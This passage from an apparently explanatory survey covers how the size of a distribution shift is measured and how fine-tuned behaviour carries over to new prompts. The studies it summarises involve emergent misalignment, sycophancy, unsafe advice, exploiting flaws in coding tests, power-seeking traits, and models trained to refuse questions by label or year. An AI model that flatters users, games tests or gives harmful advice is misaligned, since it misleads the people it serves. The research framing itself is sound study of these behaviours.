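The figure fell to 26% in the last layer, and to 25% in the middle layer when the researchers averaged over all tokens in the prompt. A similar change in activations doesn't necessarily mean a similarly harmful answer. The experiments used only Qwen models, and the researchers trained only small add-on matrices instead of the full models.

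### When the instructions change

The distances so far are between user prompts. Deployed models also receive a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's message. A behaviour learned under one system prompt may not appear under another.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, compared activations directly with text embeddings as predictors of when it does. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove it afterwards. The model behaves better without the instruction, but other system prompts can bring the behaviour back. The researchers measured how similar each system prompt was to the training context, and how often the behaviour returned. They did this for emergent misalignment and for a harmless habit of writing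 in capitals:

| Behaviour | Model | Correlation with activation similarity | Correlation with text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Emergent misalignment | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity was a fair guide to misalignment but a slightly misleading one for capitals, probably because some test prompts told the model *not* to use them. An instruction and its opposite share a subject and most of their words, so a text encoder puts them close together.

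The comparison somewhat favours activations, because Kwon and colleagues picked the layer that correlated best and had no similar choice to make for text embeddings. They also recorded the activations in the fine-tuned model, so the similarities already reflect what the model learned in training. The distances would therefore differ between training methods, as in the BERT experiments on Amazon reviews.

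Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, measured the cosine distance between a model's average activations with and without a system prompt before fine-tuning, and then tried changing that distance. They trained 120 models, each to pick up one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or praising wrong answers, under one of 15 system prompts. The greater a prompt's distance, the more the behaviour tended to stay confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

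Zhao and colleagues intervened by training the model, on unrelated web text, to respond under a "playful" system prompt as it would with no system prompt. This reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. They then trained the unwanted behaviours under the playful prompt. The difference between how often the model flattered users under that prompt and under other prompts fell from 26.0 to 5.6. The difference fell from 18.5 to about zero for exploiting flaws in coding tests, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for mentioning goblins.

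Few studies of shift size include an experiment like this, and it gives better evidence than any of the correlations do that activation distance reflects something causal. The evidence isn't conclusive, because training the model to give the same answers in two contexts changes more than the distance between them. This distance runs from the training context to the model's default state, whereas Li and colleagues measure from the training prompts to the test prompts.

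### Distances between values

Developers who train a model to be honest usually hope it will improve in other ways too. Researchers need to know which values are near honesty and which are far from it to say how far the effects of this training extend, but values described in similar words may call for very different behaviour. "Acknowledging uncertainty about facts" and "answering factual questions without hedging" are similar phrases about the same subject, but training a model on one could easily make it worse at the other.

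Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested this on 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. They fine-tuned four models on 49 of the values, one value at a time, using both SFT and DPO. They then tested every model on all 66 values with about 11,000 scenarios in which an assistant must choose between two values.

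Let a be the model's score on value v₂ before training on value v₁, and a′ its score afterwards, both between 0 and 1. The transfer score G is the change as a share of the largest change possible in that direction:

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rose or stayed the same

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / a if it fell

Suppose a model scores 0.60 on respecting users' choices, and training it to give honest feedback on creative writing raises this to 0.70. The score rose by 0.10 out of a possible 0.40, so G is 0.25. If the score had fallen to 0.45, it would have dropped by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, and G would be −0.25. A G of −1 would mean that the model never respected users' choices after training.

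Liu and colleagues then asked which measure of similarity between two values best predicts G. The simplest measure, the cosine similarity between text embeddings of the values' written descriptions, barely predicted G, with a correlation of 0.05.

Their best methods used activations and reached 0.45. One of them compares *persona vectors*. A value's persona vector is the average activations for answers that support the value minus the average for answers that oppose it, and two values count as close if their vectors point in similar directions. Neither the choice of layer nor the formula for G made much difference. The similarities were also much the same in all four models, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.84. This is encouraging, given that Boglioni and colleagues found conflicting orders for OPT and OLMo2.

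The text encoder accounts for only part of the 0.05 result. When the researchers embedded the supporting and opposing answers instead of the descriptions, the same encoder did much better, though still not as well as the activations. A one-sentence description of a value seems to be a poor summary of what a model learns from examples of that value.

#### The ceiling, and why distance cannot reach it

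Similarity is symmetric, so honesty is as close to kindness as kindness is to honesty, but transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other. Liu and colleagues estimated how well a symmetric measure could do by correlating G with a symmetrised version of itself, and got 0.89. The correlation of 0.45 is about half that, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

The ceiling of 0.89 is less reassuring than it looks because, if symmetrising means averaging each score with the score for the opposite direction, half of every average is the score being predicted. The ceiling would be about 0.71 even if transfer in one direction were unrelated to transfer in the other. A ceiling of 0.89 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.58 between the two directions.

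Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, found that traits affected each other much less symmetrically after SFT than after GRPO. They raised one of 24 traits at a time, such as cooperation or power-seeking, and measured the effect on the others. The correlation between the effect of raising trait A on trait B and the effect of raising B on A was 0.18 for SFT and 0.56 for GRPO. Training a model to be spiteful, for example, changed its reasoning style far more than training its reasoning style changed how spiteful it was.

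They did each SFT run only once, with just 50 examples, so noise probably lowered the figure. But noise can't fully explain it, because the same SFT experiment on other models predicted the effects at 0.71. No distance, whether computed from text or activations, can predict transfer well when it is this asymmetric. Hunter and colleagues tried several other predictors, including forecasts by a strong language model, and concluded that none dominates.

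### Grading value shifts by their wording

These results are a serious problem for any study that trains a model on one value and ranks the others from near to far by comparing their descriptions. That ranking would be a nearly arbitrary guide to transfer. Even if one training method's advantage appeared to grow with distance in the ranking, this could not support a claim about larger shifts, however many values the study covered.

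Sorting values into categories by their wording has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues scored taxonomies on whether training on values in the same category had similar effects, with 0 as chance. A taxonomy based on text embeddings scored 0.95, while one based on persona vectors scored 2.61. A researcher who trained on a value from one category of the text-based taxonomy and tested on a value from another would therefore have only a weak reason to call the test out-of-distribution.

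Liu and colleagues trained 64 models on sets of six values each, then checked whether the models returned to those values after a conversation in which the assistant had already violated them. Models trained on sets with similar persona vectors were more robust, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the descriptions did not correlate significantly with robustness (0.12).

Text distance may still suit some studies of values. All 66 values came from one document about how a good assistant behaves, so they differed only slightly, and a text encoder may be better at separating a question about taxes from one about music. Studies that embed the test prompts, like the ICML work on political leanings, also measure something other than the similarity of two descriptions. But they would be more convincing if they showed that activations from the original model give the same order.

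Even a good set of activation distances may suit one training method better than another. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, patterns of transfer correlated at 0.87 or higher across models trained by the same method, but at only 0.58 to 0.69 between SFT and DPO. The two methods also used different training data, which may explain part of the difference. Hunter and colleagues found that effects under GRPO predicted effects under SFT only weakly (0.42). A value can therefore be near the training data under one method, meaning that training carries over to it, but far away under another.

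## Reading shift size from what transfers

Researchers measure the distance between distributions mainly to predict transfer, but distances computed in advance predict it imperfectly. They can instead measure transfer first and describe the shift by the result. To do this, they train many models on the same data, score each one on an ID and an OOD test set, and see how the OOD score depends on the ID score. If the relationship is much the same for every model, it reflects the two test sets and not just one model.

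Measuring shift size by what transfers doesn't require choosing a text encoder, a layer or a distance formula. It gives a result in units people care about, such as the share of unsafe answers, and reflects whatever the models respond to, including format differences that a reader might overlook. One model's drop in score isn't enough to measure the shift, because the drop depends on how well that model learned in the first place.

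### Accuracy on the line

The idea comes from image recognition. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted their accuracy on familiar and shifted images, using a probit scale for both. The probit of a rate p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. A rate of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% about 1, and 98% about 2. The scale stretches the extremes, so the step from 98% to 99% is about eleven times as long as the step from 50% to 51%.

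On this scale, the models often fell on a straight line with an intercept α and a slope β:

Φ⁻¹(OOD rate) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(ID rate)

If every model did equally well on both test sets, α would be 0 and β would be 1.

One comparison tested models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, on a newer set of photos collected in a similar way. It covered 1,060 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. A line relating in-distribution performance to out-of-distribution (OOD) performance accounted for 99.7% of the variation in OOD performance. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

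A fitted line predicts a particular OOD score for each ID score, whereas Ben-David and colleagues' bound gives only a ceiling on the error.

Miller and colleagues also proved that such a line appears in a simple mathematical model with two classes, each a round cloud of points. The shift multiplies the signal (each cloud centre's distance from the midpoint) and the noise (each cloud's spread) by separate factors, and moves the centres in a random direction. For linear classifiers, the slope is the signal factor divided by the noise factor, so a shift that reduces the signal to 70% of its original size and leaves the noise unchanged has a slope of 0.7.

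The line doesn't always appear. Among models trained on images of breast tissue, those with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Models pretrained on other images fell on a different line for wildlife photos, though not for satellite images. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy.

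Pretraining seems to matter for language models too. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that the pretraining data determined how a model's loss on one dataset related to its loss on another, while model size and architecture had little effect.

### A gap that changes when the shift does not

Suppose that a pair of test sets has an intercept of −0.5 and a slope of 0.8. These are invented numbers, but they show what happens to three models that learn the training task to different degrees:

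| ID rate | Probit of ID rate | Probit of OOD rate | OOD rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.50 | 31% | 19 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.53 | 70% | 20 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.36 | 91% | 8 |

The gap is 19 points for the first model, 20 for the second and 8 for the third, although the training data, the test data and the line are the same for all three. (Along the line, the gap peaks at about 23 points, when the ID rate is near 75%.) A researcher who measured the shift by the gap would conclude that the shift was less than half as large for the third model as for the second.

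This can also produce a false claim that one method's advantage widens. Suppose a nearer test set has an intercept of −0.2 and a slope of 1. Method A scores 90% in-distribution and method B scores 99%, and both fall exactly on each test set's line. On the nearer set, A's gap is 4 points and B's is 1. On the further set, the gaps are 20 and 8. B's advantage has grown from 3 points to 12, but B is no more robust than any other model that scores 99% in-distribution.

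Kirk and colleagues' RLHF model scored higher than their SFT model on familiar instructions, which could explain part of its smaller gap on Sequential Instructions. A better test would be to train many SFT models, fit a line relating in-distribution scores to scores on each OOD set, and see whether the RLHF models lie above it. Miller and colleagues recommend this sort of comparison for any method meant to improve robustness. RLHF's advantage would widen meaningfully if its models were further above the line on the more distant test sets.

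Even then, someone would have to decide which test sets are further, and a line doesn't always settle this because it has two parameters. Suppose one test set has an intercept of −0.5 and a slope of 0.8, and another has an intercept of −0.9 and a slope of 1.1. A model with an ID rate of 50% would score 31% on the first and 18% on the second, while a model with an ID rate of 99% would score 91% and 95%. The lines cross, so the order of the test sets depends on how much the model has learned.

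### Unsafe advice and sycophancy

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) applied the method to behaviour instead of accuracy. They used SFT to teach five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic, which here means agreeing with users who are wrong. A judge model then classified the answers, and the rate for each domain was the share that showed the behaviour.

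For unsafe advice, each model was trained on questions about either medicine or extreme sports, then tested on the other subject and on cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social life. For sycophancy, the training questions were about law or medicine, and the other test domains were finance, security and sports.

The main results cover 14 pairs of domains. In every pair, one line fitted to all five models had an R² of at least 0.9. This is impressive, since the models come from four families and one, Falcon Mamba, has a very different architecture. But a high R² is easier to get when outcomes vary widely, and here the learning rates (which set how much a model changes at each training step) ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², so some runs would have barely changed the models.

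Predicting the rates of a model left out of the fit is a harder test. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted each line to four models, then used the fifth model's ID rates to predict its OOD rates. They did this for 18 pairs of domains, including four in which the models learned sycophancy from medical questions. An R² of 1 would mean perfect predictions, and an R² of 0 would mean predictions no better than always guessing the fifth model's average OOD rate.

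| Behaviour | Median R² for held-out models | Tests with R² below 0 | Median typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice | 0.67 | 7 of 50 | 10.1 points |
| Sycophancy | 0.94 | 0 of 40 | 9.9 points |

The typical prediction errors are almost the same, although R² is much higher for sycophancy. R² compares the error with how much the rates vary, so the same error gives a lower R² when the rates vary less. An error of 10 points is small enough to distinguish a behaviour that spreads widely from one that hardly spreads, but too large to show whether one training method has a gap a few points smaller than another's.

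The worst prediction, with an R² of −6.81, was for OLMo-3-7B trained on extreme sports and tested on cooking questions. OLMo's slope from sports to medicine was also unusual, at 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. Its slope from medicine to sports was 0.82. Hunter and colleagues found the same kind of asymmetry between traits.

#### What changes the slope

Weight decay, which penalises large weights, and LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the full model, are common ways of restraining fine-tuning, but they had little effect on the slope for unsafe advice. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, neither changed the slope for any domain by more than 0.13. Restraining the model more strongly could reduce unsafe advice about home repairs, but mostly by reducing how much unsafe medical advice it had learned to give.

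The choice of layers mattered more. The slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers of each model, and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. The slope was lower for the last three layers in all ten pairs of unsafe-advice domains.

A lower slope doesn't guarantee less transfer, because the intercept can change too. The researchers therefore compared the OOD rates of runs with nearly the same ID rate. Training the last layers reduced unsafe OOD answers by a median of only 2 percentage points across all the comparisons, but by a median of 28 points when both models had learned the behaviour well, with ID rates of at least 50%.

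The same pattern appeared in a model trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and scored against reference answers, so the judge model can't be the whole explanation. The researchers don't know why depth has this effect. Adding an "unsafe" direction to the activations of a single layer had the most effect in the middle of the model, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth.

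The slope was much lower when training changed only the last layers, even though both experiments used the same medical and home-repair questions. Because the slope depends on the kind of training as well as the two domains, researchers who use it to measure the size of a shift can't treat it as a fixed property of the data.

The measured size of a shift also depends on the behaviour. Sycophancy transferred almost one for one, with lines close to OOD rate = ID rate whichever layers the researchers trained. By this measure, going from legal questions to sports questions is hardly a shift for sycophancy. This may be partly because the prompts share a form. In the published examples, a legal question and a medical question both begin with the user giving a name and stating a mistaken belief. A model could learn to agree with any prompt of that form, and the subject would then matter very little.

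The slope is at least less sensitive to the choice of judge than the raw rates are. Mukherjee and colleagues classified about 547,000 answers about medicine and home repairs in two ways. They counted 25.4% of the answers as unsafe with their own method and 4.3% with a stricter one from earlier work on emergent misalignment. The raw gaps would be very different under the two methods, but both gave roughly straight lines, with slopes between about 0.56 and 0.70 for ordinary fine-tuning.

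### Is it circular?

If a shift's size is defined by its effect, that size can't explain the effect. Ranking Kirk and colleagues' Reddit splits by how much SFT performance dropped has the same problem.

The best reply is that a fitted line makes predictions that can be wrong. Four models determine the line, and the fifth model's OOD rates could have fallen far from it. Most of the predictions were reasonably good and some failed badly, so the line is more than a summary of how much the first four models transferred. A developer who has fitted a line could estimate how a new model will behave in the second domain by testing it only in the first.

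However, these predictions are for new models on old test sets. Researchers have to test several models on a new domain before they can fit a line for it, and a developer can't do that for situations nobody has foreseen. Researchers also can't use the line to tell an unfamiliar test set from a harder one.

In a simple enough setting, researchers can define the size of a shift without referring to any model's performance, then derive its effect on performance. In *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington studied regression on high-dimensional inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. They call one shift harder than another if its test inputs vary relatively more in the directions where the training inputs varied little. With the overall scale of the inputs held constant, they proved that this definition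 determines how their models respond to shifts of different strengths, and that ID and OOD error have an exact linear relationship.

That avoids the circularity, but only for a model far simpler than a language model. It also gives only a partial order, because one shift can be harder than another in one respect and easier in a different one, so neither counts as larger. If this happens with such simple data, there is little reason to expect that every pair of prompt sets can be ranked.

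### How far the model moved

Some studies use "distributional shift" for something else: how much fine-tuning changed the model's own answers. This is easy to confuse with the size of a shift in the data. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measure it as the KL divergence between the base model π₀ (the model before fine-tuning) and the fine-tuned model π, on prompts x from the new task:

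KL(π₀ ‖ π) = average over x of Σ π₀(y | x) · log(π₀(y | x) / π(y | x))

The sum is over possible answers y. Suppose the base model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. If the fine-tuned model says "yes" 60% of the time, the divergence is about 0.02. If it says "yes" 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.51. The divergence would be 0 if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

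Shenfeld and colleagues used the divergence to explain forgetting, the loss of old abilities during training on a new task. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and tested them on unrelated benchmarks. At the same performance on the new task, models trained with RL forgot less than those trained with SFT.

To find out why, they built a small experiment in which a network had to say whether an image showed an even or an odd digit. Any even digit was a correct label for an image of an even digit. RL rewarded every correct label, while SFT trained the network on one arbitrary choice among them. A curve based only on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method they used. Changes in the network's activations accounted for at most 55%, and changes in its weights for at most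 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

In the small experiment, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL when its correct labels were chosen to require the smallest possible divergence from the base model. This is good evidence that RL's advantage in that experiment came from how little it changed the network. RL trains on answers the model produces, so it tends to find solutions that already had fairly high probability under the model.

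But the divergence can't rank test sets, because it gives one number for each fine-tuned model, measured on the new task, rather than one for each test set. For example, the divergence of a model trained on medical advice wouldn't show whether cooking or home repairs is further from medicine.

A model can also keep its old abilities without applying what it learned in fine-tuning to new situations. If fine-tuning barely changed the model, its scores on distant benchmarks would hold, and its ID and OOD scores might both look stable. But if the training was meant to make it more honest, it might be no more honest than before in those distant situations. A small drop in scores is therefore weak evidence that a trained value generalises, unless the study also shows that training changed behaviour in those situations.

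Later results cast doubt on how well the divergence predicts forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that RL forgot less than SFT and moved the models less. But the correlation between divergence and forgetting across their models, methods and tasks was only 0.52. These are some of their results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Training | KL divergence | Average drop on other tasks |
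|---|---|---|
| SFT on its own correct answers, general knowledge | 39.3 | 34.6 points |
| SFT on a larger model's answers, general knowledge | 48.4 | 28.9 points |
| SFT on a larger model's answers, arithmetic puzzles | 1,254.7 | 24.2 points |
| RL, arithmetic puzzles | 70.6 | −0.6 points |

RL on the puzzles moved the model further than either kind of SFT on general knowledge, but caused no forgetting. The divergences on the puzzles may be larger partly because the answers are longer. KL divergences from different tasks can't be compared directly.

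*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar problem. Larger divergence went with more forgetting in models trained on invented news articles, but with biomedical documents, three of the four correlations between divergence and forgetting were negative. Each used only six models, so this is weak evidence against the rule that forgetting increases with divergence. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) looks for a better explanation inside the model. In its experiments with a small Qwen model, RL preserved more of the internal circuits behind old abilities than SFT did, but learned the new task more slowly.

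Chen and colleagues also varied the size of the shift in a very simple simulation, where bell curves represented what a model already knew and what it had to learn. RL kept the old knowledge almost intact when the new target was fairly close to the model's starting point, but it too began to cause forgetting as they increased the distance from 4 units to 6.

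## Does the kind of shift matter more than its size?

In a simulation with bell curves, one number can describe a shift completely, because only the curve's position changes. Prompts can change in subject, task, format and date, and these changes have no obvious common unit. It is unclear, for example, whether moving from medical questions to financial ones is a larger shift than moving from giving advice to writing summaries. Some researchers think a good enough measure could answer this. Others think there is no general answer, because a model can be robust to one kind of change and fragile to another.

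*The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) places shifts on a single scale. It pairs each training problem in code reasoning with test variants at five levels, D0 to D4. D1 changes the problem's language, D2 changes its story, and D3 uses a different problem from the same category. The levels are easy to understand, but their order is a judgement, and a new story is arguably a smaller change than a new language. Li and colleagues also use a single scale, but they derive it from measured activations.

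Seegmiller and Preum found nearly the same loss rate for new user groups and new places, although the measured distances were very different. This is hard to reconcile with a single scale of shift size, but their choice of rival models may explain it. A better test would change only one thing at a time.

### Changing the subject or changing the request

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, ran such a test on emergent misalignment. They separated a prompt's domain (what it is about) from its task (what it asks the model to do). They used three domains, medicine, finance and sports, and four tasks:

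- Advice: the user describes a situation and asks what to do. One harmful answer tells someone who feels better that they can simply stop taking their antidepressant.
- Tutoring: the user asks for an explanation. A harmful answer gives a confident but distorted one, such as that riders in speed sports should go as fast as feels confident, even beyond their skill.
- Critique: the user asks for an opinion on a text. A harmful answer praises the dangerous parts.
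- Summarising: the user pastes in a passage. A harmful summary leaves out the warnings.

Crossing the domains with the tasks gives a grid of 12 cells, each with 4,100 training prompts and 400 test prompts. The researchers fine-tuned models from three families (Qwen, Llama and OLMo) on the harmful answers from one cell at a time, then tested each model on every cell. They also used a broader set of 240 prompts covering 29 subjects and all four tasks.

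A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (how safe, truthful and helpful it was) and separately for coherence. An answer counted as emergent misalignment if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold keeps nonsense out of the count. The calculation excludes refusals, so a model that refused most requests could still have a high rate of emergent misalignment. On 400 answers, the judge agreed with a human annotator 88% to 96% of the time, depending on the task.

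In all three models, harmful behavior carried over more readily to new domains than to new tasks. A model trained on harmful medical tutoring, for example, tended to remain harmful when tutoring people about finance or sports, but less so when asked for a critique. Advice and tutoring were an exception, since harmful behavior spread easily between them. Askin and colleagues suggest this is because both let the model tell the user directly what to do.

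The choice of training task also affected how much harm spread overall. These are the misalignment rates of the OLMo models, averaged over all 12 test cells:

| Training data grouped by | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| Task | Advice 52.3%, tutoring 62.7%, critique 46.7%, summarising 24.2% |
| Domain | Medicine 46.1%, finance 47.9%, sports 45.5% |

The averages differ by up to 38.5 points between tasks but by only 2.4 points between domains. The scoring may partly explain the low figure for summarising. The researchers accepted harmful summaries with alignment ratings of up to 40 into the training data, because many misleading summaries scored above 30, but they kept the test threshold at 30. A model that had learned to write such summaries would therefore have some of them counted as harmless.

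#### Harm that travels better in one direction

Transfer between cells can also be one-sided, as Hunter and colleagues found for traits. In a related experiment, Askin and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to imitate a misaligned copy of itself, instead of training it directly on harmful examples. The rows show which cell had made the copy misaligned, and the columns show how often the new model then gave harmful answers:

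| Source of the harm | Medical tutoring | Medical advice | Finance tutoring | Sports summarising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 74.8% | 45.2% | 25.8% |
| Sports summarising | 8.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% | 24.5% |

Fine-tuning on harmful medical tutoring made sports summaries about as bad as fine-tuning on harmful sports summaries did (25.8% and 24.5%), but the harmful sports summaries hardly affected medical tutoring.

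In the top row, changing the task from tutoring to advice raised the rate by about 10 points, while changing the domain from medicine to finance lowered it by 20. Task therefore matters more than domain on average, but not for every pair, and the effect of changing the task depends on which task the model moves to.

Askin and colleagues also tried to repair misaligned models by fine-tuning them on harmless answers. Data from almost any cell brought the misalignment rate close to zero, whichever task had caused the misalignment. The distance between cells is the same whether the training data are harmful or harmless, so distance alone can't explain why harm spread unevenly while the repair spread almost everywhere.

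### A grid with known similarities

The natural-language grid is limited as evidence that the kind of shift matters more than its size, because nobody has established that medicine and finance are as far apart as advice and summarising. If the three domains are close together and the four tasks are far apart, size alone could explain the result.

To deal with this, Askin and colleagues built an artificial language in which they could set both similarities. Its basic units are "steps", which stand for ideas. Each step can appear as several short strings of tokens. A domain is a set of 16 steps with probabilities for which step follows which. A prompt is a sequence of three to six steps from one domain, and a task is a rule for choosing the steps that make up the answer.

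Every task has two valid answers. In the main tasks, for example, the researchers divided the 64 steps into two sets. One answer is the first step in the prompt that belongs to set 1, and the other is the first that belongs to set 2. The researchers called the set 1 answer "aligned" and the set 2 answer "misaligned", though neither is better. They pretrained a small GPT-2 model on both kinds of answer, fine-tuned it to give the aligned answer everywhere, and then trained it briefly on misaligned answers in a single cell.

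They measured the similarity of two domains from their tables of step-to-step probabilities, T_a and T_b:

domain similarity = 1 − ‖T_a − T_b‖ / (‖T_a‖ + ‖T_b‖)

Here ‖T‖ is the sum of the absolute values in the table. The similarity of two tasks is the number of steps that their first sets share, divided by the number of steps that appear in at least one of those sets. If each set has 32 steps and they share 28, the similarity is 28/36, or 0.78.

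The test domains had similarities of 1, 0.40, 0.21 and 0.09 to the training domain, and the test tasks had similarities of 1, 0.78, 0.60 and 0.33 to the training task. Two randomly chosen halves of the 64 steps would also have a similarity of 0.33 on average, so both scales run from identical to roughly unrelated. This makes the comparison between domains and tasks fairer than it first appears.

Misalignment spread further when either the domain or the task was more similar to the fine-tuning data, but task similarity had the stronger effect. Misaligned answers remained common in dissimilar domains when the task was the same, but were much rarer when the task changed, even in similar domains.

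This is better evidence than the natural-language grid provides, but it has a confound. Every prompt begins with a label that identifies its task, and every answer ends with task-specific tokens, while domains have no such labels. Even a small change of task therefore comes with a new label, which could partly explain the sharp drop.

Results from a simpler version of the language suggest that labels matter. In one task, the aligned answer is the last step in the prompt and the misaligned answer is the first. Another task asks about the step that makes up more than half of the prompt, but if there is none, the aligned and misaligned answers are again the last and first steps. Majorities are rare because the prompts are short and no step can follow itself, so the two tasks nearly always have the same answers. After training on misaligned answers to a third task, the misaligned rate rose by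 28 to 39 points on the first-or-last task and by roughly zero on the majority task. The labels might explain this difference, since the rules hardly can.

Pretraining changed the results too. On the hardest task, the misaligned rate in cells outside the training cell rose from about 7% to 15% as the share of misaligned answers in the pretraining data rose from 32.5% to 100%. The fine-tuning and test data were the same throughout, so no distance computed from them could have predicted the increase.

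### Prompts that leave more room for harm

Prompts from the same cell can also differ in how easily a model can give a harmful answer that still makes sense. Askin and colleagues call this a prompt's "EM surface". A language model rated it as low, medium or high from the prompt alone. For example, it is much easier to give a harmful but sensible answer to a user who has had enough of her husband and asks what to do than to one who asks whether Grandma's rules for cooking steak are correct.

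Prompts rated as having more room for harm generally drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning. Like open-endedness in Li and colleagues' study, this could distort the apparent effect of distance. The broad test set avoids part of the problem because it has equal numbers of prompts with low, medium and high ratings, balanced across the four tasks. Models still tended to do worst on the task they had been trained on, so differences in room for harm can't fully explain the effect of task.

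*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that fine-tuned models with the same misalignment rate on a standard set of eight questions can be misaligned in very different ways. Training on one cell may therefore produce different behaviour in two other cells even if their misalignment rates are equal.

Kirk and colleagues claim that RLHF's advantage grows with the shift. If the pattern in the grid holds more widely, RLHF might instead help with new kinds of request rather than with larger shifts in general. RLHF had no clear advantage when the domain changed from Reddit posts to news articles and the task stayed the same. The advantage appeared on Sequential Instructions, which changes what the prompts ask for. This explanation is speculative, since Askin and colleagues studied harmful behaviour and did not compare SFT with RLHF.

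### Identical questions with different labels

A shift that barely changes the text can still severely reduce performance. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built two test sets from the same multiple-choice science questions. The sets differ only in the text above each question, which is "Distribution: A" in one set and "Distribution: B" in the other.

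They started with Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, and used SFT to teach it two ways of behaving, or "policies":

- "Alice" gives her name, answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions.
- "Bob" gives his name, refuses A questions and answers B questions correctly.

After this stage, the model behaved as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, whichever label it saw. It got 40% of the questions right in each set. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to 0. When they trained on B instead, the results reversed.

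The model had not forgotten any science, because the questions were the same. It had learned to be Alice, and Alice refuses B questions.

#### How training chooses a policy

Barzdukas and colleagues describe the model as a mixture of policies π₁, π₂ and so on, where policy i has weight wᵢ:

π(answer | prompt) = Σ wᵢ · πᵢ(answer | prompt)

The weights add up to 1, and the model computes them from a set of scores, with a higher score giving a higher weight. Suppose that training can change the scores but not the policies. If rᵢ is the average reward of policy i on the training prompts and R is the average reward of the whole mixture, each score changes at this rate:

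rate of change of score i = wᵢ · (rᵢ − R)

For example, suppose Alice and Bob each have a weight of 0.5, and their average rewards on A questions are 0.6 and 0. The mixture's average reward is 0.3. Alice's reward is 0.3 above that average, so her score rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and Bob's falls at the same rate. Rewards on B questions don't affect these rates. This continues until the model is almost always Alice.

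Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy with less than the highest reward goes to zero. They also prove that if several policies tie for the highest reward, those with larger starting weights gain on the others. A model could have two policies that do equally well in training but behave differently elsewhere. Training would favour whichever started with more weight, however far the new situation was from training.

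The experiment worked on larger models too. These are accuracies before and after reinforcement learning on A questions, averaged over five runs:

| Model | A questions | B questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.0% → 63.0% | 40.4% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3% → 79.1% | 38.5% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4% → 65.0% | 34.5% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.4% → 91.8% | 44.3% → 0% |

In another version, the researchers removed the labels and used one set of questions on science and another on reading comprehension. Training on the reading comprehension questions raised accuracy on them from 17.2% to 34.3% and reduced accuracy on science from 36.5% to zero. The effect doesn't depend on the names either. When one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese, training on B questions made the model reason in Chinese on nearly all questions and reduced its accuracy on A questions from 55% to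 11%.

Text distances can't show whether the shift in the label experiment matters, because that depends on what the model has learned about the label. The average embeddings of the two sets should be nearly identical, since the questions are the same. A classifier would separate the sets by their labels and give the maximum proxy A-distance, but it would have done so even before the SFT stage, when the model had no reason to treat the labels differently.

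#### Year markers

The researchers also replaced the letters with years, to imitate a developer who keeps a model up to date by training it on recent tasks. They taught the model three policies, with cutoff years of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Under each policy, the model answers questions marked with years up to the cutoff and refuses all later ones. At first the model mostly used the 2024 policy.

Reinforcement learning on questions marked 2025 moved the model to the 2025 policy, and further training on questions marked 2026 moved it to the 2026 policy. Accuracy on each year's questions improved as the model trained on them, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout.

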